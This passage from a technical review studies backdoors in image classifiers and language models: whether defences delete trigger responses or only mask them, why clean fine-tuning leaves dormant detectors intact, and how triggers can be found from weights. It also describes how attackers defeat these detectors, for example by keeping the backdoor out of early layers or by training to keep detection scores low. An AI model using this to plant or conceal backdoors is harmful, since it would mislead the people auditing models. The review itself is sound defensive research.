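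Anchoring also depended on the trigger. The ASR after two epochs was 50% for natural business phrases and for clauses at the start or in the middle of a prompt. It was 100%, no better than the clean base model, for a trigger based on sentence structure and for one that required two clauses together.

Nearly all of these controls come from one research group and one model with half a billion parameters, and many used only 12 prompts and a single seed. The head start also varied in size. An adapter with three triggers and three malicious commands had a first-epoch loss of 1.649 after projection, which is much closer to the clean model's loss than 0.399 was, yet its ASR reached 100% after one epoch in the larger test. The loss is therefore useful for comparing treatments of one adapter, but no single value indicates danger for every adapter.

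Results on other models were mixed. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing six directions again kept the ASR at 0% after one epoch. On InternLM2.5-1.8B, the same edit raised the loss from 0.16 to 1.63, but the ASR still reached 100% after one epoch. Fu and Gao suspect that this model's combined attention matrices put too much into one adapter.

### When the trigger and the ordinary task share a direction

It would be convenient to remove the trigger's direction and leave everything the adapter does on ordinary prompts. Fu and Gao measured whether the two can be separated. In each matrix they took the main direction of the trigger signal, $u_{\text{bd}}$, and the main direction of the adapter's output on clean prompts, $u_{\text{clean}}$, and calculated

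$$S=(u_{\text{bd}}^\top u_{\text{clean}})^2.$$

$S$ is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. The average was 0.547, which corresponds to an angle of about 42°. For two random directions in an eight-dimensional space, the average would be 0.125.

This is a case of superposition, but it doesn't show that the backdoor and the ordinary task use the same mechanism. Both signals pass through the same $B$ matrix, which favours its strongest output direction, as it did with the polite endings. So some of the overlap would probably appear between any two signals in the adapter.

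Whatever causes the overlap, it prevents an edit that protects the clean direction from removing the backdoor. Such an edit deletes only the part of the trigger direction at right angles to $u_{\text{clean}}$, leaving a fraction $S$ of the squared signal, here more than half. Fu and Gao tested an edit of this kind, modelled on the refusal-sparing projection in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. It left an ASR of 58.3% on the 12 prompts before any retraining, and one epoch of retraining raised it to 100%. This result may not apply to the original method, which edits full-sized weight matrices with many more directions to choose from.

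A similar caution applies to their test of LoRA-Patch. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, describe a defence that edits no weights at all. It is designed for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The defender calculates a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, for the trusted base model and again with the suspect adapter attached. While the model runs, the patch adds a vector to the activations in the last eight layers:

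$$\hat h=h+\alpha_b\,b+\alpha_o\,o.$$

Here $b$ is the base model's refusal direction and $o$ is the part of the adapted model's direction perpendicular to $b$, both scaled to length 1. The two $\alpha$ values set the strength of the patch. On adapters trained for school maths, the patch lowered the average ASR from 74–78% to 39–50%, depending on the model.

Fu and Gao instead tested a weight-edited version, which deletes the trigger direction from $B$ and strengthens the clean direction. Its ASR was 0% at first and 100% after one epoch, with a loss of 0.235. These figures are for their version, not the original patch, which leaves the poisoned adapter unchanged. Anyone who stops adding the original patch's vector therefore restores the backdoor without any training.

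Huo and colleagues found a possible warning sign of a backdoor in how far an adapter rotates the model's refusal direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, five backdoored adapters rotated it much further from the base model's than a clean adapter did. But an attacker can train against this measurement. When the researchers penalised this rotation during poisoning, the backdoors still worked, and the patch's average relative reduction in attack success rate fell from 56% to 22%.

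### Which measurements predict relearning

Moving a treated model's weights further from the original does not always protect it better against relearning. In research on unlearning, Siddiqui and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model is harder to retrain on forgotten material if its weights have moved further. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distance Is Not Enough*, using Llama 3.2 models that had unlearned facts. In the 3B model, a pruning method moved the weights more than 100 times as far as a training method called NPO. After relearning attacks, the score for reproducing the forgotten text rose by an average of 0.204 in the pruned model and 0.106 in the NPO model.

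Across 30 treated models, the rank correlation between distance and relearning was −0.36, where −1 would mean that more distance always went with less relearning. It was only −0.10 without the models treated by the paper's own pruning method. Chen and colleagues got a much stronger correlation by asking which weights had moved. For the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, they define

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^{r}}{x_j^{f}},$$

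where $x_j^f$ is the input's typical activation on material to forget and $x_j^r$ is its activation on material to keep. (A small constant prevents division by zero.) With $D$ for the squared change in each weight, their predictor is

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

This measure is high when the treatment changed the weights that matter for the forgotten material and left alone those that matter for the rest. Its correlation with relearning was −0.78, or −0.74 when the paper's own method was excluded.

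As in the toy network, a weight gets no gradient while its input is inactive, so retraining on ordinary text can't restore a weight whose input is active only on forgotten material. An attacker who has the forgotten material can reactivate that input, but the correlation was still strong in that harder test. However, FRAG mostly separates pruning from ordinary training and ranks the training methods only roughly. The study did not test FRAG on backdoors.

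The theory in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) predicts that unlearning mostly changes the directions that account for most of a model's activity, and that an attacker can reverse these changes most easily. This is another reason why a large change to the weights may give little protection. The paper recommends changing the minor directions instead, because changes there are harder to reverse.

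For backdoors, the best-supported measure of what a treated model retains is how much of the update still responds along the trigger's directions. Yang and colleagues' results on vision-language models are consistent with this. OrthoPurify removed most of the energy along the hijacked directions, while Fine-Pruning left nearly all of it, and the backdoor returned more slowly after OrthoPurify.

Looking at activations instead of weights doesn't settle the matter. Zhu, Wei and colleagues used a version of Zhu, Liang and Wu's activation score, on which a higher value means a closer resemblance to the backdoored network. Their scores for two attacks can be set beside their retuning results:

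| Defence | *BadNets* score | ASR after retuning | WaNet score | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.62 | 3.6% | 0.58 | 6.9% |
| SAU | 0.17 | 96.9% | 0.18 | 96.1% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.16 | 88.6% | 0.22 | 97.7% |
| BI-BAU | 0.15 | 3.6% | 0.18 | 12.8% |

WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the image, and SAU is another defence that trains on altered images. The networks treated with ANP looked the most backdoored but hardly relearned the backdoor, while those treated with SAU looked almost as clean as BI-BAU's and relearned it almost completely. Zhu, Wei and colleagues take BI-BAU's low scores as further evidence of deep removal, but SAU's networks had similar scores and did not resist relearning as BI-BAU's did. The scores may come from copies of the networks treated separately from those in the relearning tests, though that would hardly explain gaps of more than 80 points.

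A defender comparing treatments should therefore rely little on the overall size of the weights, their singular values or the total amount changed. The defender can learn more from the remaining trigger signal, the position of the backdoor on the line between the backdoored and treated models, and the loss on a few poisoned examples if there is a clean model for comparison. All three require the trigger or a good substitute, and the second also requires the original backdoored weights.

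## Why does training often hide a capability instead of deleting it?

The remaining trigger signal helps predict relearning, but it doesn't explain why training leaves so much of the signal behind. The way gradient descent works explains much of this, and the toy network can show the simplest part.

### Clean data give a dormant detector no gradient

The toy network's score is $m = 2x - 1 + v\,h$, with $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(ws)$. If $\mathcal L$ is the loss on one picture, the chain rule gives

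$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial v}=\frac{d\mathcal L}{dm}\,h,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w}=\frac{d\mathcal L}{dm}\,v\,\mathrm{ReLU}'(ws)\,s.$$

On a picture without a sticker, $s$ and $h$ are both 0, so both gradients are 0 no matter how wrong the answer is. Training on a million clean pictures would leave $w$ at 1 and $v$ at −4. In 2018, Liu and colleagues explained the failure of fine-tuning alone this way, and it is why they prune first. *BAN* (2024) gives the same explanation and adds noise to the neurons during fine-tuning so that the backdoor ones become active.

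Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this directly on language models. They put up to eight backdoors into each model, then trained it for 20 steps on ordinary web text. In Llama-3.1-8B, this had no effect on the attack success rates. When 1% of the text samples (about 200) contained one of the triggers followed by a normal continuation, 20 steps of training removed that backdoor.

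Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every trainable weight a little at each step, can weaken a dormant detector. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, a weight that gets no gradient shrinks to $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ of its size after $T$ steps. The same factor appears in the analysis of unlearning in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026). The weight that recognises stop signs shrinks too, but training on clean pictures keeps rebuilding it. The toy backdoor stops working once $w$ and $v$ have both halved. At a learning rate of 0.00003 and a decay of 0.1, that takes about 231,000 steps, and the detector remains at half strength. Decay does not affect frozen weights, such as the $W_0$ under a LoRA adapter.

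*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction from a single minimum. The toy network's clean loss is flat along $v$ and $w$, so the proof doesn't cover it. Weight decay adds very little curvature. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies backdoors in models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. At ordinary learning rates, 25 passes over 9,000 clean examples left the ASR at 99% or more, whatever the weight decay. Only a higher learning rate combined with strong weight decay removed the backdoor.

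Real trigger-responsive units often take some part in ordinary work, so clean training does change them. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of one clean training step as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{bd}}(\theta')\approx\mathcal L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}^\top G_{\text{clean}}.$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{bd}}$ is the loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's answer, so a low value means a strong backdoor. The two $G$s are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. A step of ordinary training leaves the backdoor unchanged if their product is zero, weakens it if the product is negative, and strengthens it if the product is positive.

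Clean training can strengthen or weaken the backdoor in the toy network. Suppose the sticker detector also responds to triangular signs. A triangular sign isn't a stop sign, so clean training lowers its stop-sign score by pushing $v$ further below −4, which strengthens the backdoor. If the detector responded to octagons instead, training on stop signs would raise $v$ and weaken the backdoor. The input weight $w$ stays at 1 in both cases, because no clean picture has a sticker.

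In the three coding models that Zhan and colleagues backdoored, the product was negative. Fine-tuning on 3,000 batches of clean coding work lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. Shared units therefore make clean fine-tuning much more effective than the toy derivation suggests, but it didn't fully remove the backdoor from any of the three models. Reinforcement learning on more coding tasks then barely changed these rates.

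### The pressure fades once the right answer wins

Clean training can also lower the ASR without changing the detector at all. If it raises the 2 in the toy score to more than 5, a stickered stop sign scores above zero even though $v$ is still −4. This takes a long time. Classifiers usually train on the log loss, which for a stop sign is

$$\mathcal L=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \frac{d\mathcal L}{dm}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

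The size of the slope falls from 0.27 when a clean stop sign scores +1 to 0.018 when it scores +4. With a learning rate of 0.1 and nothing else changing, the weight needs about 550 steps to go from 2 to 5, and about 350 of those steps are spent going from 4 to 5.

*Selective Amnesia* (2022) argues that fine-tuning hardly moves the weights of a well-trained backdoored classifier, because the network already gets nearly all clean pictures right and so its clean loss is small. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) measured the clean and backdoor losses along the straight line from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned ones. The clean loss fell all the way along, but the backdoor loss stayed low.

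Having the trigger solves the zero-gradient problem, but training is still strongest while the answer is wrong and weakens as the score rises. For a stop sign with the sticker, the slope falls from 0.95 at the original score of −3 to 0.47 at +0.1 and 0.05 at +3, so training has little effect long before the sticker's influence is gone.

In language models, the training signal can also weaken within a single answer. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal only 2% of the time, but once it has started refusing, it gives each further token of the refusal a 95% probability. When the model is trained to produce a token it gives probability $p$, the slope of the training loss with respect to that token's score has size $1-p$. The slope is therefore 0.98 for the first token of the refusal and 0.05 for each later one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*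 (2026) argues that this pattern continues over many training steps, so safety training changes how answers begin but leaves the model's ability to continue a harmful one untouched. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) similarly traces shallow safety training to gradients that concentrate on early tokens.

Neither paper is about backdoors, but the same arithmetic applies to them. *Simulate and Eliminate* trains the model to start with a good answer when the prompt contains the trigger. The model could still be able to finish the insult if someone supplied its opening words. A low attack success rate (ASR) wouldn't rule this out, because the model generates its own first word in that test.

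### New weights can outweigh the old ones

Even when the trigger is present and the gradient is strong, training can either weaken the link between the trigger and the response or strengthen something that opposes it. Pirate training seems to have done the latter. *Erase or Hide?* offers a way to tell the two apart inside a network.

For each neuron $i$ and each token $k$ of a question, Yang and colleagues multiply the neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability:

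$$A_{i,k}=h_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_{i,k}}.$$

A positive value means the neuron supports the answer $y$, and a negative value means it opposes $y$. The researchers take each neuron's highest and lowest values over the tokens, average each over the facts to be forgotten, and compare the averages before and after treatment. Erasing a fact should reduce the positive influences, while hiding it should strengthen the negative ones.

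In the toy network, the same calculation on the score for the wrong answer, $-m$, gives the sticker detector an influence of +4. Setting $v$ to 0 reduces this to 0. Adding the second detector instead leaves it at +4 and creates a new influence of −4.

The unlearning methods that Yang and colleagues tested mostly behaved like the second detector. The new opposition appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which tokens attend to which others, so the methods seem to have blocked access to the fact without removing it.

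The measure is somewhat biased towards this finding. For a one-token answer, every influence contains the factor $P(1-P)$. If unlearning lowers $P$ from 0.9 to 0.33, that factor rises from 0.09 to 0.22, and every influence more than doubles even if the neuron's effect on the underlying scores is the same. Positive influences would seem to persist and negative ones to grow. But another measurement also supports the finding. Yang and colleagues checked whether each layer ranked the right answer above a random wrong one. After a method called gradient difference, which raises the error on facts to forget and lowers it on facts to keep, some later layers ranked the right answer higher only about 20% of the time. A model that lacked the facts would be near 50%, so anyone who could read those layers could recover many of the facts by choosing the lower-ranked answer.

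Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to the unlearning objective:

$$\mathcal L+\lambda\sum_{i\in I^-}\sum_{(x,y)}\left\lVert A_i^{\,t-1}-A_i^{\,t}\right\rVert_2.$$

$I^-$ is the set of neurons with negative influence, and $t$ counts training steps. The penalty discourages training from strengthening these neurons, so training has to weaken the neurons with positive influence instead. In the toy network, the penalty would limit the second detector, leaving $v$ or $w$ as the easier weight to change.

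The table gives accuracy on questions about forgotten facts after retraining. The models had answered all these questions wrong beforehand, and the retraining examples didn't include them.

| Unlearning method | Llama 3.2, after a tenth of the facts | Llama 3.2, after ordinary instructions | Qwen2.5, after a tenth of the facts | Qwen2.5, after ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
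| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 13.0% |

The questions have three options, so a model that guessed would get a third of them right. Only the figures well above 33% are clear evidence of hidden knowledge. The most striking of these is for Qwen2.5, where training on 1,000 instructions unrelated to the facts reversed the unlearning done by gradient ascent. SSIUU did best in every column, but its lead over NPO is hard to interpret because both are below the guessing rate. The training procedure also makes a shallow result more likely, because Yang and colleagues stop unlearning as soon as accuracy on the forgotten facts reaches 33%.

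A mask can consist of many small weight changes instead of a few strong opponents. Suppose training has to raise the toy score by 4. Changing one output weight moves the network a Euclidean distance of 4. Spreading the change over 100 units that are all active on the stickered sign moves each weight by 0.04, for a distance of 0.4. Methods that penalise departures from the original model therefore favour many tiny changes.

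Studies of toxic language found a similar effect. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO had spread a small shift across many neurons, which together moved the model's activations away from the region that sets off its toxic neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found a less consistent pattern in several models. The neurons' output weights had barely changed direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between old and new. A little over half of the neurons pushed less towards toxicity than before, and the rest pushed more.

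For backdoors, the closest evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied defences that reduced the original trigger's attack success rate to chance. Other patterns that look nothing like that trigger still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Any classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples, so this alone doesn't show that the backdoor survived. They therefore also checked whether the new patterns shift the network's features in the same direction as the old trigger did.

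### Two features on one axis

Masking is especially useful to a network when deletion would damage something else. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, study this in a network small enough to follow every weight. It receives 16 features, compresses them into four numbers and tries to reconstruct all 16:

$$h=Ex,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(Uh+b).$$

Sixteen features can't each have their own dimension in a four-dimensional space, so they have to share dimensions. This is called superposition. In the clearest case, features A and B point in opposite directions along one axis. Together they contribute $e_B(x_B-x_A)$ to $h$, where $e_B$ is B's direction and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the amounts of A and B in the input.

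Deleting the axis deletes both features. More generally, if the cosine between two directions is $\rho$, projecting out one of them leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the other's squared length. For the trigger and clean directions that Fu and Gao measured in LoRA adapters, about 45% would remain. An oblique projection can remove one direction and keep the other exactly, but it has to magnify some inputs by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This factor is almost six if A and B are 10° short of opposite, and if they are exactly opposite, no linear edit can remove one and keep the other.

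Samanta and colleagues then trained the network to suppress its output for B by adding a penalty on that output to the reconstruction error, while keeping $E$ fixed. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that an input containing B gets a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.504, and A's reconstruction error didn't change. Projecting out B's direction hid B equally well but more than doubled the error for A.

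Training changed only B's output weights and its constant $b_B$. The penalised objective is lowest when B's output is one seventeenth of its usual size, and an output of that size would still distinguish inputs with B from those without it. Instead, training mostly pushed the value going into the ReLU below zero. Once that value is negative for every input, the output has no gradient, so the weights can stay there.

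As a made-up example, suppose the ReLU's input is $0.6(x_B-x_A)+b_B$ and suppression has lowered $b_B$ from −0.1 to −0.8.

| Input | Value before the ReLU | Suppressed output | Output with $b_B$ restored | Absolute value instead of ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Neither | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only A | −1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

The suppressed outputs are identical, but the values they are computed from still rank the inputs correctly, so restoring one number brings the detector back. In 100 trained networks, this edit raised the average AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815, and the output then detected 35.5% of inputs containing B with about 1% false alarms.

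The last column also raises the output for B, but this isn't a recovery because the output rises even more when B is absent. In the trained networks, the absolute value gave an AUROC of 0.159, far worse than chance. Someone who looked only at inputs containing B would have concluded that the feature was back. Similarly, in a reactivation test for a backdoor, a high ASR doesn't show that the model's response to the trigger has returned if the retrained model also shows the unwanted behaviour on clean inputs.

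The small edit, restoring the old constant, stopped working when Samanta and colleagues let the compression matrix $E$ train too. The length of $e_B$ fell from 0.2 to 0.002, and the AUROC stayed at chance after the edit. To find out why, they trained the suppressed networks on only the other 15 outputs. The length of $e_B$ fell to 0.0025 when B still appeared in the inputs, but stayed at exactly 0.2 when they set B to zero in every input.

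In the first of these runs, B disturbed the other outputs without helping to predict them. If B is independent of the other features, with variance $\sigma_B^2$, and the rest of the network stays fixed, their average error over $n$ outputs is

$$\mathcal L(e_B)=\mathcal L(0)+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,e_B^\top H e_B,$$

where $H$ measures how strongly each direction affects the other outputs. Gradient descent shrinks every part of $e_B$ that affects them.

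This may help explain the results for backdoors. Clean fine-tuning leaves out the trigger, which amounts to setting B to zero. Exact purification resembles training with B present. If the defender adds the real trigger to randomly chosen pictures, the trigger is independent of their content, so it can only interfere with the right answers. Training can then reduce errors by weakening the network's representation of the trigger, as well as the final link to the attacker's class.

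After suppression, a simple linear probe could no longer find B, but a more flexible one, built from decision trees, still had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.93 before. A little noise reduced it to chance. The results are also specific to a tiny artificial network. Adding one more trainable layer made restoring the constant almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.538, and restoring it requires a copy from before the suppression.

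### Removal can require learning something new

A theorem from November 2026 shows that weakening something in a model can be the wrong goal for deletion. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) compares a model trained on all the data with one retrained from scratch after removing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it.

In their construction, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and every example contains a shortcut, an input equal to $y$ times a constant. It also contains two numbers, $p_1$ and $p_2$, each +1 or −1 before scaling. In the data to keep, their product $p_1p_2$ equals $y$, and in the data to forget it equals $-y$. The researchers multiply both numbers by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in the first group and by $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ in the second, so the average of $y$ times the scaled product is

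$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon-\varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)=0.$$

Over the full data, the product does not predict the label, so the network learns only the shortcut. After the deletion, the product always predicts the label. The network represents the product with squared terms, and the gradient for a weight inside a square grows with the weight. The product feature therefore grows faster and faster and eventually becomes much larger than the shortcut, however small $\varepsilon$ is. As a result, the retrained model relies on a feature that the model trained on the full data never had.

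A common alternative to retraining is to train on random labels for the forgotten data, with or without further training on the rest. This leaves the shortcut stronger than the new feature by a factor that tends to $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$, which is about 50 when 1% of the data is deleted ($\varepsilon = 0.01$). In the retrained model, the ratio tends to zero. Gradient ascent on the forgotten data reaches the right balance, but it can take nearly as long as retraining.

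Edits that only remove things, such as pruning a neuron or projecting out a direction, can remove a shortcut but can't create a feature that the weights don't contain. This matters for a backdoor if the network learned the trigger instead of something it should have learned. Suppose most of the training pictures of one rare road sign carried a sticker, all with correct labels. The network might learn the sticker and never learn the sign. Zeroing the sticker detector would then leave it unable to recognise the sign, and only new training could help.

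Most of the backdoors in the experiments above are different. The *BadNets* traffic-sign network had almost the same clean accuracy as one trained without the poison, so it can't have been missing many useful features. A finished model already has the useful features, so if an attacker poisons it, subtracting the poisoned update can be enough. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) does roughly this. It trains the backdoored model further on triggered data, treats the resulting change in the weights as the trigger's direction, and subtracts it, which removes the backdoor and keeps clean performance. The theorem shows only that subtraction can fall short, and it is most relevant to poisoned pretraining data.

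Dolgova and colleagues also explain why two models with the same outputs can behave differently later. Suppose one model has an output weight of 2 and a feature of 1, and another has an output weight of 1 and a feature of 2. Each multiplies the two numbers, so both output 2. The gradient for the output weight is proportional to the feature, so a training step that lowers the first model's weight by 0.1 lowers the second's by 0.2, and the outputs become 1.9 and 1.6. A strong feature behind a weak output weight therefore lets the output change quickly, as with the toy detector after a defender sets $v$ to 0.

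One study used eight unlearning methods to remove 20 of an image classifier's 100 classes. Most did well on the standard tests, but none closely matched the features that a model retrained without those classes produced on the forgotten images. Some of the unlearned models kept too much of the original model, while others lost features that retraining would have preserved. With a new output layer trained to identify flowers, the retrained model was 90.3% accurate, and the model unlearned with random labels was 75.5% accurate.

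### From forgotten facts to triggers

The zero-gradient experiments and the alternative triggers are directly about backdoors. *Erase or Hide?*, *Hidden, Not Deleted* and the theorem are about unlearning in general, and they apply to backdoors to different degrees.

Masking and shared directions work the same way whether the hidden thing is a fact or a response to a trigger. Relearning scores differ between the two, because a network can easily learn an ordinary capability it never had. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, a network that had never seen one of the ten handwritten digits recognised it 95.3% of the time after the researchers refitted only its last layer. Networks that had unlearned the digit scored between 96.8% and 98.5%, so the high scores mostly show that digits share features. By contrast, when Min and colleagues retuned a clean image classifier, its attack success rate rose only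 to 2.7%. Fast relearning is therefore much better evidence of a retained backdoor than of a retained fact, provided that the test uses few enough triggered examples.

Unlearning is usually judged against a model retrained without the deleted data. That standard is correct by definition for a privacy request, but for a backdoor it works only if the defender has found nearly all the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) manipulated 1% of the training data, then retrained without the manipulated examples that the defender knew about. Knowing 80% of them was not enough to remove the harm. An unlearning method that exactly matched this retrained model would therefore keep the backdoor.

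In the same study, one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a *BadNets* backdoor when the defender had identified only a tenth of the poisoned data. But it significantly reduced overall accuracy, and it failed completely when the manipulation confused two classes instead of adding a trigger. None of the methods tested handled both problems, so success against one kind of unwanted learning is weak evidence of success against another.

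## Can reading the weights alone show that no trigger response remains?

The measurements that best predict relearning, such as the remaining trigger signal, require the trigger or a good substitute. A defender seldom has either, but usually has the weights. Inspecting the weights could lead to three different claims: that the model contains a trigger response, that the inspection found none, or that none exists. A defender who wants proof that a treatment worked needs the third claim. The second is not enough, because even a poor search can find nothing.

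### Subtracting a reference model

Most inspection methods compare the suspect model with a reference, usually the public base model it was fine-tuned from. Subtracting the reference weights from the suspect's gives the update $\Delta W$, which the SVD splits into terms $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ with input directions $v_i$ and output directions $u_i$.

The matrix a language model uses to pick the next token can also translate a direction into words. This matrix, $E$, has one row per token, and multiplying it by the model's final vector gives every token a score. Multiplying $E$ by $u_i$ instead shows which tokens that direction affects most. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with rows $(1,0)$ for "stop", $(0,1)$ for "speed" and $(0.7,0.7)$ for "sign". For $u=(-0.6,\,0.8)$ the scores are −0.6, 0.8 and 0.14, so the fine-tuning changed how the model chooses between "stop" and "speed" and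 hardly affected "sign". The scores don't show which word became more likely, because flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the term unchanged. They are also only approximate for early layers, whose output passes through many other layers before it reaches $E$.

This reading can reveal what a backdoor makes the model write. To look for the trigger, an inspector checks which input tokens $\Delta W$ responds to most strongly.

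### Flagging triggered prompts as they arrive

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the output directions to monitor a model while it runs. In every layer, they take the 20 strongest directions from each of two weight differences, one in the attention module and one in the MLP. They run ordinary prompts through the model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They flag a later prompt if its similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range, then widen that range to include it.

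The $n$-th ordinary prompt has about a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan measured rates below 1% throughout their experiments on backdoored models.

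Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Their monitor flagged at least 93% of the triggered conversations in eight of nine set-ups, and 67% in the ninth. The triggers in the ninth included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary prompts, and Zhong and Raghunathan think that these had widened the range the monitor treated as normal. The monitor did much better with other trigger words.

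The monitor works best when the trigger is missing from the calibration data. For audits before release, the researchers ran a large set of conversations through a model and looked at the ones with the most extreme values on each direction. This method, by contrast, can reveal a backdoor only if some of the conversations contain the trigger.

Both uses require prompts as well as weights. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used a singular-vector score to judge whole models without prompts, and the score's AUROC was 0.456, slightly worse than guessing. The paper's own method reached 0.721, but only with 24 backdoored reference models for each base model.

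### Naming the trigger

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads the input side without running the suspect model. The models tested are small language models that answer questions about capital cities. They normally correct a user who suggests the wrong city, but after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" they agree with the user. Khilar also trained them on decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which don't change the answer, so that a method couldn't succeed just by detecting unusual phrases.

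The method gives token $k$ a score at layer $l$,

$$\sigma_l(k)=\text{average of }\lVert \Delta W\,x_l(k)\rVert,$$

where $x_l(k)$ is the vector that represents the token when it reaches that layer of the base model. The average runs over the matrices that read this vector in one attention module or MLP. These raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the task. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own scores in several clean fine-tuned models, which have mean $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$:

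$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}.$$

Suppose a common token scores 10, and its scores in clean models average 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A trigger token scores only 3, but its scores in clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The common token has a $z$ of 1 and the trigger token has a $z$ of 8.

The method returns the token with the highest $z$ in the early layers. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, that token was part of the real trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. The result is more convincing because Khilar fixed the formula before inventing these triggers.

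An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. The method identified none of the triggers in 16 models whose attacker had kept the backdoor out of the early layers and disguised the gap. It also failed on both triggers tested when the attacker had trained the model to keep the score low, while the backdoor still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The trigger still ranked first in at least one place in each of those models, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. None of the models in the main tests had more than half a billion parameters, and Khilar considers larger models the most important open question.

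### A one-page summary for a language model to read

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) mainly reads the output side of the weights. The test models are versions of Gemma 3 270M that write code for web requests. After a trigger phrase, a backdoored version sends the request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

A script compares the fine-tuned weights with the base model's and writes a one-page, 80-row summary. Half of the rows list tokens that lie along the main directions of the weight changes. For the other half, the script takes each token from a few example answers, feeds it to the base and fine-tuned versions of the last MLP, and lists the tokens that the fine-tuned version favours more. In one backdoored model's summary, one row shows that where the model is about to write "test", the fine-tuning favours "invalid". None of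 22 clean models had this change.

GPT-6 Astra then reads the page and a brief description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. In a small repeat with a one-billion-parameter model, it flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.

A hidden rule can also be harmless. Bulut trained some models to rename a variable or add a harmless header to the request after the trigger phrase. Astra flagged none of these 16 models, even though 12 of their pages listed a token from the rule. With so few models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Astra flagged only one of the 47 redirecting models when the brief said the owner wanted the redirect. The weights can show that a model responds to something, but we can't decide whether the response is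 a backdoor without knowing what the owner asked for.

Another control was less informative. Bulut trained 640 clean models on tasks that openly asked for ".invalid" addresses, and Astra flagged only five. But the word "invalid" almost never appeared on these models' pages, so the control rarely tested whether Astra would mistake it for a backdoor.

The method missed many other backdoors:

| Backdoored models | Flagged from the weights |
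|---|---|
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the address | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful rules proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| Redirect to ".invalid" in a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

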